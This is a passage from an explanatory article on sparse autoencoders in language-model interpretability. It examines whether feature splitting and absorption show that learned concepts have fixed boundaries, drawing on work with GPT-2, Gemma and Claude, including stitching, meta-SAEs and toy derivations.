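# Feature Splitting and Absorption as Evidence about the Granularity of Learned Concepts

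## What are feature splitting and absorption, and what would a fixed concept boundary be?

Feature splitting and feature absorption are two behaviours of sparse autoencoders, neural networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into a list of recognisable parts. Both concern granularity, or how finely the list divides that activity. In splitting, a small autoencoder may have a single entry for mathematics where a large one has entries for algebra and geometry. In absorption, an entry that seems to cover every word beginning with S may miss some of them. Some researchers had hoped that with enough capacity the lists would settle on the concepts the model uses. So far they have not, which leaves open whether language models lack fixed concepts or autoencoders fail to find them.

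### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the activation has 768 numbers and can be treated as a vector in a 768-dimensional space. Directions in that space have proved easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

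Most of this research assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction. Projecting the activation onto the direction then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, separate a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version every concept has a direction, and an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of them,

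$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the present input. In the weak version only some concepts work this way. The weak version has good support, from classifiers that read a concept off a direction and from interventions that push activations along one. The strong version has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

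A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposal that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap. This can work as long as few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a two-dimensional plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this case from the one where no feature is active.

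Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out. Much of the evidence for it comes from neurons with several unrelated meanings, but such neurons can also arise without superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the picture is right, and each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list that nobody has seen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the list from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, usually much longer than $h$ and mostly zeros. Its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

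$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$. The decoder's output is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each entry of the SAE is a latent, which consists of a rule for when it fires ($z_i > 0$) and a decoder direction $d_i$ that it adds when it fires. The dictionary is the list of all the directions, and its width is the number of directions.

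To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in it, and adjust the SAE to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of latents that fire on an input, but a count doesn't respond to small adjustments, so it gives no gradient for training, whereas the sum does. However, halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

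The researcher doesn't specify an SAE's concepts, but does choose its width and the strength of the sparsity penalty (or, in designs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, the value of $k$). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same penalty and with widths from 768 to 98,304. Average L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. All eight SAEs therefore describe a token with about forty dictionary entries, though the dictionaries differ greatly in size. The error was still falling at the largest width, so the loss gives no obvious width at which to stop.

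According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), of the two terms in the SAE loss, only the reconstruction term is directly tied to what the model does, while the sparsity penalty is a proxy for interpretability. An SAE can therefore lower its loss in ways that don't correspond to anything in the model.

### Latents and features

A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model itself represents. A latent may capture one feature, part of one, or a mixture of several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction and treats a latent as a pair consisting of its firing pattern and its direction. Two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect step along perpendicular directions, with perfect reconstruction in both cases. Whether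 two dictionaries contain "the same" latent can therefore depend on whether we compare firing patterns or directions.

The literature uses these words loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that are called features, and gives the SAE's dictionary entries as the dominant usage. The terms "feature splitting" and "feature absorption" follow that usage, so splitting primarily describes what happens to a latent. Whether anything in the model is divided in the same way has to be investigated separately.

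Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. Philosophers usually require more of a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that many SAE entries may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, but finds others less clear and suggests that some may be closer to whole propositions.

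### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a wider one. For example, a narrow SAE may have one latent for mathematics, while a wider one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent also carries the general feature. For example, a latent for "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short", but a latent for "short" does, and it encodes the first letter along with the word's other features.

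Later papers credit the discovery of splitting to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), who trained SAEs on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption*, which is also the source of the S example. They studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 in that SAE looks like a detector for words beginning with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number and 1 is perfect. But it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. The model can still spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the same activations) does detect the S. Someone who inspected only the inputs on which latent 6510 fires would not learn that it misses "short".

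Splitting is not always a defect. Chanin and colleagues also found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They regard this split as harmless because both latents are easy to find and a user may well prefer to have them separate. Absorption is worse for the user because the general latent's label is then wrong on inputs that are hard to predict.

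### Two kinds of boundary

"Boundary" can mean two things here. A membership boundary determines which inputs fall under a concept, such as whether a given sentence is about mathematics. A unit boundary determines where one concept ends and another begins, such as whether algebra and geometry are one concept or two. Two librarians can agree on which books belong under mathematics and still disagree about whether the subject needs one shelf or twenty.

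*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts both phenomena in terms of sets of inputs, which makes the difference easy to see. If $\theta$ is the set on which a broad latent fires, a clean split gives

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

In splitting, the narrow latents together cover what the broad one covered, with hardly any overlap, so the outer membership boundary stays the same while the number of units changes. In absorption, the general latent's set is missing some of the specific concept's inputs, so membership itself changes. The unit boundary changes too, since the latent for "short" now includes part of the direction for "starts with S".

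Here, a concept boundary is fixed if it does not depend on the SAE's width, sparsity, design or random initialization. A fixed boundary can still be fuzzy. The concept can have borderline cases, and the model can represent it by degrees, as long as the borderline region stays the same whichever SAE one uses. Being fixed is also a weaker requirement than being canonical. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Mathematics, for example, could be a stable unit of some model even if it can be divided into parts.

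An SAE's design can directly shape a latent's boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activation space where a latent fires under several SAE designs. With the ReLU encoder above, that region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat cut. The latent's boundary is therefore flat whatever the shape of the model's own concept, so it will not fit a concept with a curved edge. Designs that keep the $k$ largest activations produce regions of a different shape, and so suit different concepts.

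### Three hypotheses about the model

Under the one-level hypothesis, the model has separate concepts at a single level of detail. There would be a fixed list of concepts, each with fixed boundaries. Mathematics, for example, would be on the list either as one item or as several, but not both. This is the simplest reading of a conjecture, which Leask and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues, that a wide enough SAE might find a set of "true features".

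The nested hypothesis allows several levels of concepts, one inside another. Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the child of another if the parent is active whenever the child is. Such a model would represent a sentence about quadratic equations as both algebra and mathematics. Its boundaries would be as fixed as on the one-level hypothesis, but no single granularity would be correct, and a flat list of features would represent the hierarchy poorly.

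On the continuous hypothesis, concepts come in families that vary smoothly along a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional surface in activation space, with no natural boundaries within a family. Shi and colleagues cite a report of a model that represents character counts along such a curve. Latents can cover the curve piece by piece, but the SAE would then determine where one piece ends and the next begins. This is the only hypothesis on which unit boundaries are missing, and even here the family as a whole may have a boundary, such as one that separates character counts from colours. A single model's concepts could also be nested in one domain and continuous in another.

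These differences affect what would count as success. Barez and colleagues call the formal ideal identifiability. Suppose activations arise from a true dictionary $D^*$ as $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, where $z^*$ holds the true strengths and $\epsilon$ is noise. The SAE is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the entries. This definition assumes that $D^*$ exists, which is true under the one-level and nested hypotheses but doubtful under the continuous hypothesis.

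### What would count as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only so far as the two predict it differently. For an observation $E$ and hypotheses $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

If the last ratio is close to one, the observation leaves the odds where they were, however striking it looks.

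When a mathematics latent splits into algebra and geometry latents in a wider dictionary, the split is consistent with four accounts of the model's concepts. Algebra and geometry may be the model's real items at a single level, which the narrow dictionary combined because it had too few entries. Mathematics may instead be the real item, since extra latents may lower the loss without matching anything new in the model. On the nested hypothesis, the two dictionaries have captured different levels of the tree. On the continuous hypothesis, the wider dictionary has cut the same surface into smaller pieces. Similarly, a clustering program asked for twenty clusters returns twenty, whether the data contain twenty groups or none. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open whether a finer set of latents reflects structure in the model or only a better score on the training objective.

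A latent that fails to fire where expected is ambiguous too, although absorption looks more informative than splitting. The standard explanation of absorption assumes that a general feature and a specific one occur together, and that the penalty is lower when one latent is active instead of two. But the same pattern could arise without a general feature. A model might have a feature for each branch of mathematics and none for mathematics as a whole. A narrow dictionary might then give algebra its own latent and cover the other branches with a second one, which would look like a general mathematics latent that fails to fire on algebra. In the case of "short", the evidence against this reading comes from outside the SAE, from the probe and the model's ability to spell. That evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can combine many single-word features to detect "starts with S".

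More detailed observations can help distinguish these hypotheses. If concepts sit at one level, meaningful splitting should stop once the dictionary has an entry for each concept. If concepts are nested, the same parents and children should reappear when the random seed or SAE design changes. If concepts are continuous, different runs should divide the same surface in different places. Each pattern supports its hypothesis only if an SAE would not also produce it when the hypothesis is false. One way to check this is to train SAEs on artificial data whose true features the experimenter has chosen.

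## What happens to features when the dictionary gets larger?

### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues found splitting in their one-layer model, which has 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on it. One test case was base64, a way of writing binary data such as images as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

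One of the three latents activated more on letters and another more on digits. The third made little sense until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable ASCII text. Together, the three latents seemed to cover everything the original had.

The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token never comes just before another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent's direction promotes a digit as the next token less strongly. Since the SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, this agreement is some evidence that the finer division is real. The same pattern appears in latents that fire on "the" in technical writing. In the narrowest dictionary, one such latent promotes generic mathematical words such as "denominator" and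 "theorem". In a wider one, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and a version for algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". This evidence is limited, because even if topics shaded into one another continuously in the model, each slice of the range would still have its own typical next words.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting occurs because a model's "true features" come in clusters with nearly the same direction, and a dictionary with too few entries returns one blurred latent for each cluster. If so, a narrow dictionary is a usable summary of the model, and choosing exactly the right width matters less than one might think. But they also raised the possibility that some features are manifolds that no finite list of single directions describes uniquely, which might be why splitting continued as the dictionaries grew. In that case, the question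 of how many features there are may not be well posed.

### Which concepts get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model. They saw splitting again, as a San Francisco latent in the narrowest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. In the same region of activation space, the two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the narrowest, so widening the dictionary had added new latents as well as splitting old ones.

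To see what determines whether a concept has a latent, the researchers gave Claude phrases that named a concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A person then judged whether an automatic description of any of the five singled out the concept. Chemical elements that appear often in text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer elements. The same was true of cities, animals and foods, with roughly the same frequency threshold.

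The threshold depends on the number of live latents, meaning those that fire. In the widest dictionary, 65% of latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three curves nearly coincide when rescaled by that number. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

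If the model had a fixed stock of concepts, larger dictionaries would eventually stop adding new ones. These curves show no sign of that, but 12 million latents may be far too few to reach the limit. The text used to train the SAEs was also very similar to the text used to train Claude, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether rare concepts lack a latent because Claude represents them weakly or because they seldom appeared in the SAE's training text.

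Claude can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest dictionary, which suggests that the SAE is at least part of the problem. A dictionary can also represent something without giving it its own latent. In the researchers' example, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

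### Moving latents between dictionaries

Both kinds of change therefore occur, and Leask and colleagues developed a method they call stitching to separate them. They insert a latent from a wide dictionary into a narrow one trained on the same activations and check whether the reconstruction improves. They applied this method to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier and to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

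Let $r = h - \hat h$ be the part of the activation that the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct. Apart from a small adjustment to the constant term, inserting latent $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. With $d_i$ of length one, the squared error becomes

$$\|r - z_i d_i\|_2^2 = \|r\|_2^2 - 2 z_i\,(r \cdot d_i) + z_i^2 .$$

The error falls if $r \cdot d_i$ is greater than $z_i/2$, that is, if enough of the missing part $r$ lies along the new latent's direction $d_i$. A latent that carries new information usually meets this condition, but a duplicate of an existing latent usually doesn't, because the reconstruction then includes the same component twice. A duplicate reduces the error only if the narrow dictionary was supplying less than half of the strength needed.

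Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the wide dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrow one. If the similarity was below a threshold, they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise, they classed it as a reconstruction latent. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2, an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.4 for Gemma.

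The dictionary with 1,536 GPT-2 latents, for example, has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The most similar of the 768 latents in the narrowest dictionary responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. Where the "make sure" latent fires, reconstruction error rises by 0.59 in the narrow dictionary and by 0.29 in the wide one. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel. Inserting all of them into the narrow dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%. Switching to the complete wide dictionary lowers the error by about 18%, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the gain.

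Reconstruction latents from the wide dictionary have to replace similar latents in the smaller one rather than being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group together. These swaps almost always reduced L0, so the wide dictionary's versions express similar information with fewer active latents. The researchers could gradually turn one dictionary into the next by inserting the novel latents and then swapping the groups one at a time.

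Novel and reconstruction latents are not sharply separated. Similarities between the two dictionaries form a continuous distribution, with a cluster near 1 and a long tail below it, and Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the work. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lower the error when inserted alone, but so do 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. The threshold therefore predicts the direction of the effect for about 80% of latents, and almost a third of the reconstruction latents add something that the narrow dictionary lacked. This casts doubt on any precise figure for how much of a wide dictionary is new, but the finding that some of it is new still holds, because some latents lower the error wherever the threshold is set.

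### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the narrow dictionary, which suggested that they might be combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first.

They began with the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents and kept only its decoder directions, each a list of 768 numbers. These 49,152 vectors were the meta-SAE's entire training data, in place of activations from text. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries of its own, called meta-latents, and approximated each decoder direction as

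$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $b$ is a constant vector, and on average only four of the strengths $a_{ij}$ are above zero for each latent. With one meta-latent for every 21 latents, the meta-SAE cannot simply memorise the dictionary and has to find directions that many latents share. After training, it explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. To label a meta-latent, the researchers gave a language model examples of the latents that use it and asked what they had in common.

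The best-known result is the decomposition of a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, give its six meta-latents with their strengths:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
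| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The Einstein latent breaks down into entries that include electricity, which was not his main subject, instead of relativity. This is because relativity is a rarer topic in text, and a list of 2,304 entries mostly has room for common topics. Other decompositions are less tidy, such as that of a latent for the Android operating system, which breaks down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

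As a broader check, Leask and colleagues showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong answers were random latents, so the general topic was often enough to identify the right one. The test shows the meta-latents carry information about the latent, but other ways of dividing the latent might have done as well.

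Meta-SAEs can also show how a split happens. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for "talk" used a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary it became seven latents, most of which combined that meta-latent with others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for imperatives at the start of a sentence. The researchers suspect this happens because directions from the narrow dictionaries recur at several widths, and so appear more often in the training data and are more likely to receive their own meta-latent, rather than because a general concept is acquiring qualifications.

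The meta-SAE shows directly that the decoder directions have shared structure, but it does not establish whether the model builds its representation of Einstein from German, scientist and the rest. Bricken and colleagues suggest that directions lie close together when they have similar effects on the model's predictions, as with base64 letters and digits. A meta-SAE could then find a common "base64" component in both, even if the model treated them as two separate, indivisible features. The decomposition also leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. The remainder for Einstein might be unique to Einstein, or it might divide further.

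A meta-latent is not necessarily more basic than the latent it helps to describe. The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary with 3,072 entries. Leask and colleagues replaced them with the closest directions from narrow dictionaries, retrained the encoder, and lost little accuracy. That supports their view that wide latents combine narrow ones, but it also means that the supposed components are what an SAE finds when it has few entries. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would return the original latents. They compare two philosophical accounts of complex concepts, one in which a concept contains others as parts and one in which it has a special relation to them, usually through the inferences it supports. Under the second account, "German" could be inferred from "Einstein" without being part of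 it, and latents might form a network with loops instead of a hierarchy.

Behavioural evidence could help to decide this, but meta-SAEs analyse only weights. According to Shi and colleagues, a strong claim about a feature requires intervening on it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tried this on a small scale with the Tokyo and Paris latents in GPT-2 Small. When they swapped the whole latents, the model placed Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. When they instead removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added one of Paris's that represents features of Romance-language words, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

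A latent thus seems to have parts that can act separately, though the evidence is slight. Japan's lead over France fell from more than 300 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The researchers found the edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. They achieved four of the fifteen possible sets of changes to country, language, continent and currency. One of the successful edits moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "us", an explanation they find unsatisfying.

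How well latents can be decomposed into shared components also depends on how the SAE was trained. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size and require each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for an ordinary one. The structure shared among latents also grew with dictionary size in ordinary SAEs but stayed about constant in Matryoshka SAEs.

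*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turned the diagnosis into a training method. It trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. In GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in both cases, an ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE separated "too hot" from "me too". Latents also fired together less, with the average strength of the correlation between pairs falling by 7.5%, but reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Automatic descriptions of the latents became only slightly more reliable, with higher scores for 51.6% of the matched pairs. A stronger penalty made latents fire together more.

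The two senses of "too" show that granularity can change while width stays the same, and that "atomic" has more than one meaning. Levinson calls a latent atomic if it stands for one coherent concept, and by that standard Einstein may well deserve a latent. Leask and colleagues call a latent atomic only if it doesn't divide into others, which rules out the Einstein latent.

### Unique, complete and atomic

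Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units. They studied only two language models, with dictionaries much narrower than those trained on Claude, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. SAEs fail the three requirements for a canonical set for different reasons, and the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

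The case against completeness is the strongest. Narrow dictionaries lack information that wider ones contain, and widening them still helped at the largest sizes in both GPT-2 and Claude. This does not prove that no dictionary could be complete, or settle what a complete one would have to include. For example, a dictionary that identifies New York City through two broader latents has the information but no latent for the city itself. Whether it is missing something depends on whether the city counts as a unit.

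The evidence on whether latents are atomic comes mainly from the meta-SAE results, with the reservations above. The list of latents is not unique, because every dictionary width gives a different one and stitching dictionaries together produces many more in between. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768 latents of the narrowest dictionary, added only those latents from the wider ones that had no close match, and retrained the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, the hybrid reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But hybrids use many more latents at a time. One with about 10,500 entries had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Which list is better depends on how much one cares about error relative to sparsity, not on the model's concepts.

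Latents from dictionaries of different widths do not form a simple tree in which every wide latent descends from exactly one narrow latent. If they did, the dictionaries would be cuts through that tree at different heights, and the tree could be canonical even if no one level was. Bricken and colleagues found that, among the mathematical latents in their small model, latents at one width both split and merge to form those at the next, and Leask and colleagues found wide latents with several close relatives in a narrow dictionary. Which latents belong together also depends on how they are linked. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues linked latents that share a meta-latent, then linked the same latents by their similarity to a narrow dictionary, and only about 29% of the links agreed.

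Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A wider one can have nine, one for every combination. Training will tend to produce the nine in the wide dictionary, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. "Blue square" then has two parents, "blue" and "square". Both have definite boundaries, so latents with several parents are no evidence against fixed concepts. They show only that a concept can sit inside more than one broader concept.

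A wide latent could also resemble several narrow ones because it lies between them on a continuum, a possibility that Leask and colleagues mention. One reader of Bussmann and Leask's report suggested distinguishing some of these cases by checking how often the finer latents fire together. Those that rarely do are probably alternatives under a broader concept, while those that usually fire in mixtures may be axes of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for colour. The reader proposed the days of the week as a test case. The research team replied that a weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 becomes latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152, and that the original lies close to their average. Alongside these single-day latents, they found some that respond to several days of the week.

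## Why does a general feature stay silent where a more specific one fires?

When a day-of-the-week latent splits into seven latents for single days, the seven together still cover the week. In absorption, the general latent stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the sparsity penalty, and an example with two features shows how much the gaps reduce that penalty.

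### Absorption in numbers

Suppose a model has a parent feature and a child feature whose directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are perpendicular unit vectors. The parent is active on 25% of inputs. The child is active on 5%, and only when the parent is also active. Each has strength 1 when active, so the activation $h$ is $f_1$ on 20% of inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ on 5%, and zero on the rest. An SAE with two latents has enough latents to represent each feature separately.

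Chanin and colleagues compare a family of such SAEs, one for each value of a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Latent $i$ fires with strength $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h)$, where $e_i$ is its encoder direction, and adds its decoder direction $d_i$:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$ the two latents match the two features exactly. As $\delta$ rises, the parent latent fires less strongly when the child is present, and the child latent makes up the difference by adding some of the parent's direction. When both features are active,

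$$z_1 = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = 1, \qquad \hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

When only the parent is active, $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ and $\hat h = f_1$. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one value to another. The sparsity penalty does. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, its expected value is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta .$$

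| Active features | Share of inputs | $z_1, z_2$ at $\delta = 0$ | $z_1, z_2$ at $\delta = 0.5$ | $z_1, z_2$ at $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

At $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete, and the parent latent fires only when the child is absent. Its decoder direction is still exactly the parent's, so checking only the direction would not reveal the problem. L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25 only at $\delta = 1$, when the parent latent stops firing on joint inputs. The penalty, however, falls steadily as $\delta$ increases, which gives training a gradient toward absorption.

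Part of this saving comes only from the child latent's longer decoder direction, which has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Under the usual rule that every decoder direction has length one, the latent has to fire with strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ on joint inputs, and the expected penalty becomes

$$0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right).$$

This still falls as $\delta$ rises, from 0.30 to about 0.27, so a little under 60% of the saving remains.

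Shi and colleagues point out that a comparison within one family does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs, but in this small case the best possible SAE does absorb. If all decoder directions have length one, the activations that build a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, because no route is shorter than a straight line. The vector $f_1 + f_2$ has length $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Full absorption reconstructs it with one latent whose activation is $\sqrt 2$, while two separate latents need activations that total 2. No dictionary of any width can reconstruct these inputs perfectly at a lower penalty than full absorption. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that when the loss also allows reconstruction error, the best dictionary still has one entry for the parent and one for the parent and child combined.

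The example doesn't involve superposition, since the two directions are perpendicular. It assumes that the child never occurs alone and that both features always have the same strength.

### What training produces

To test whether training follows this arithmetic, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The latents for these two features took the fully absorbed form, and the other two latents remained correct. Only the pattern of co-occurrence had changed, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

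Relaxing the assumptions weakens absorption without removing it. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A single latent cannot reproduce a changing ratio between two features, so the parent latent fires weakly to correct the difference, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In another variant, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 on joint inputs instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a design that has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. In that design, a latent that covers two features allows another latent to be active.

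However, trained SAEs don't always behave this way. Plascencia generated data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested in pairs, and trained 200 SAEs with the standard penalty, then 3,300 more with a faster procedure. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that clearly merged two of them. The 200 SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true density of active entries, and the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. The proportion of nested pairs made almost no difference.

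Plascencia's data are much harder than the four-feature example. About eight features are active at once when none are nested, the directions overlap heavily, and each nested child appears on fewer than one input in a thousand. The results show that training may not find a solution even if it is optimal, so researchers have to check directly whether SAEs trained on a language model absorb features.

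### A test with known answers

We can't tell where a latent fails to fire unless we know where it should. For most concepts, nobody has a list of those places, and people would disagree about whether some sentences are about mathematics, for example. But people don't disagree about the first letter of a word, and Gemma-2-2B can name it for most tokens, so the information must be somewhere in the model.

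Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word. They recorded the activation at that word's token and trained a linear probe for each letter, holding back a fifth of the words for testing. They then compared the probes with latents from SAEs of width about 16,000 and 65,000 in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

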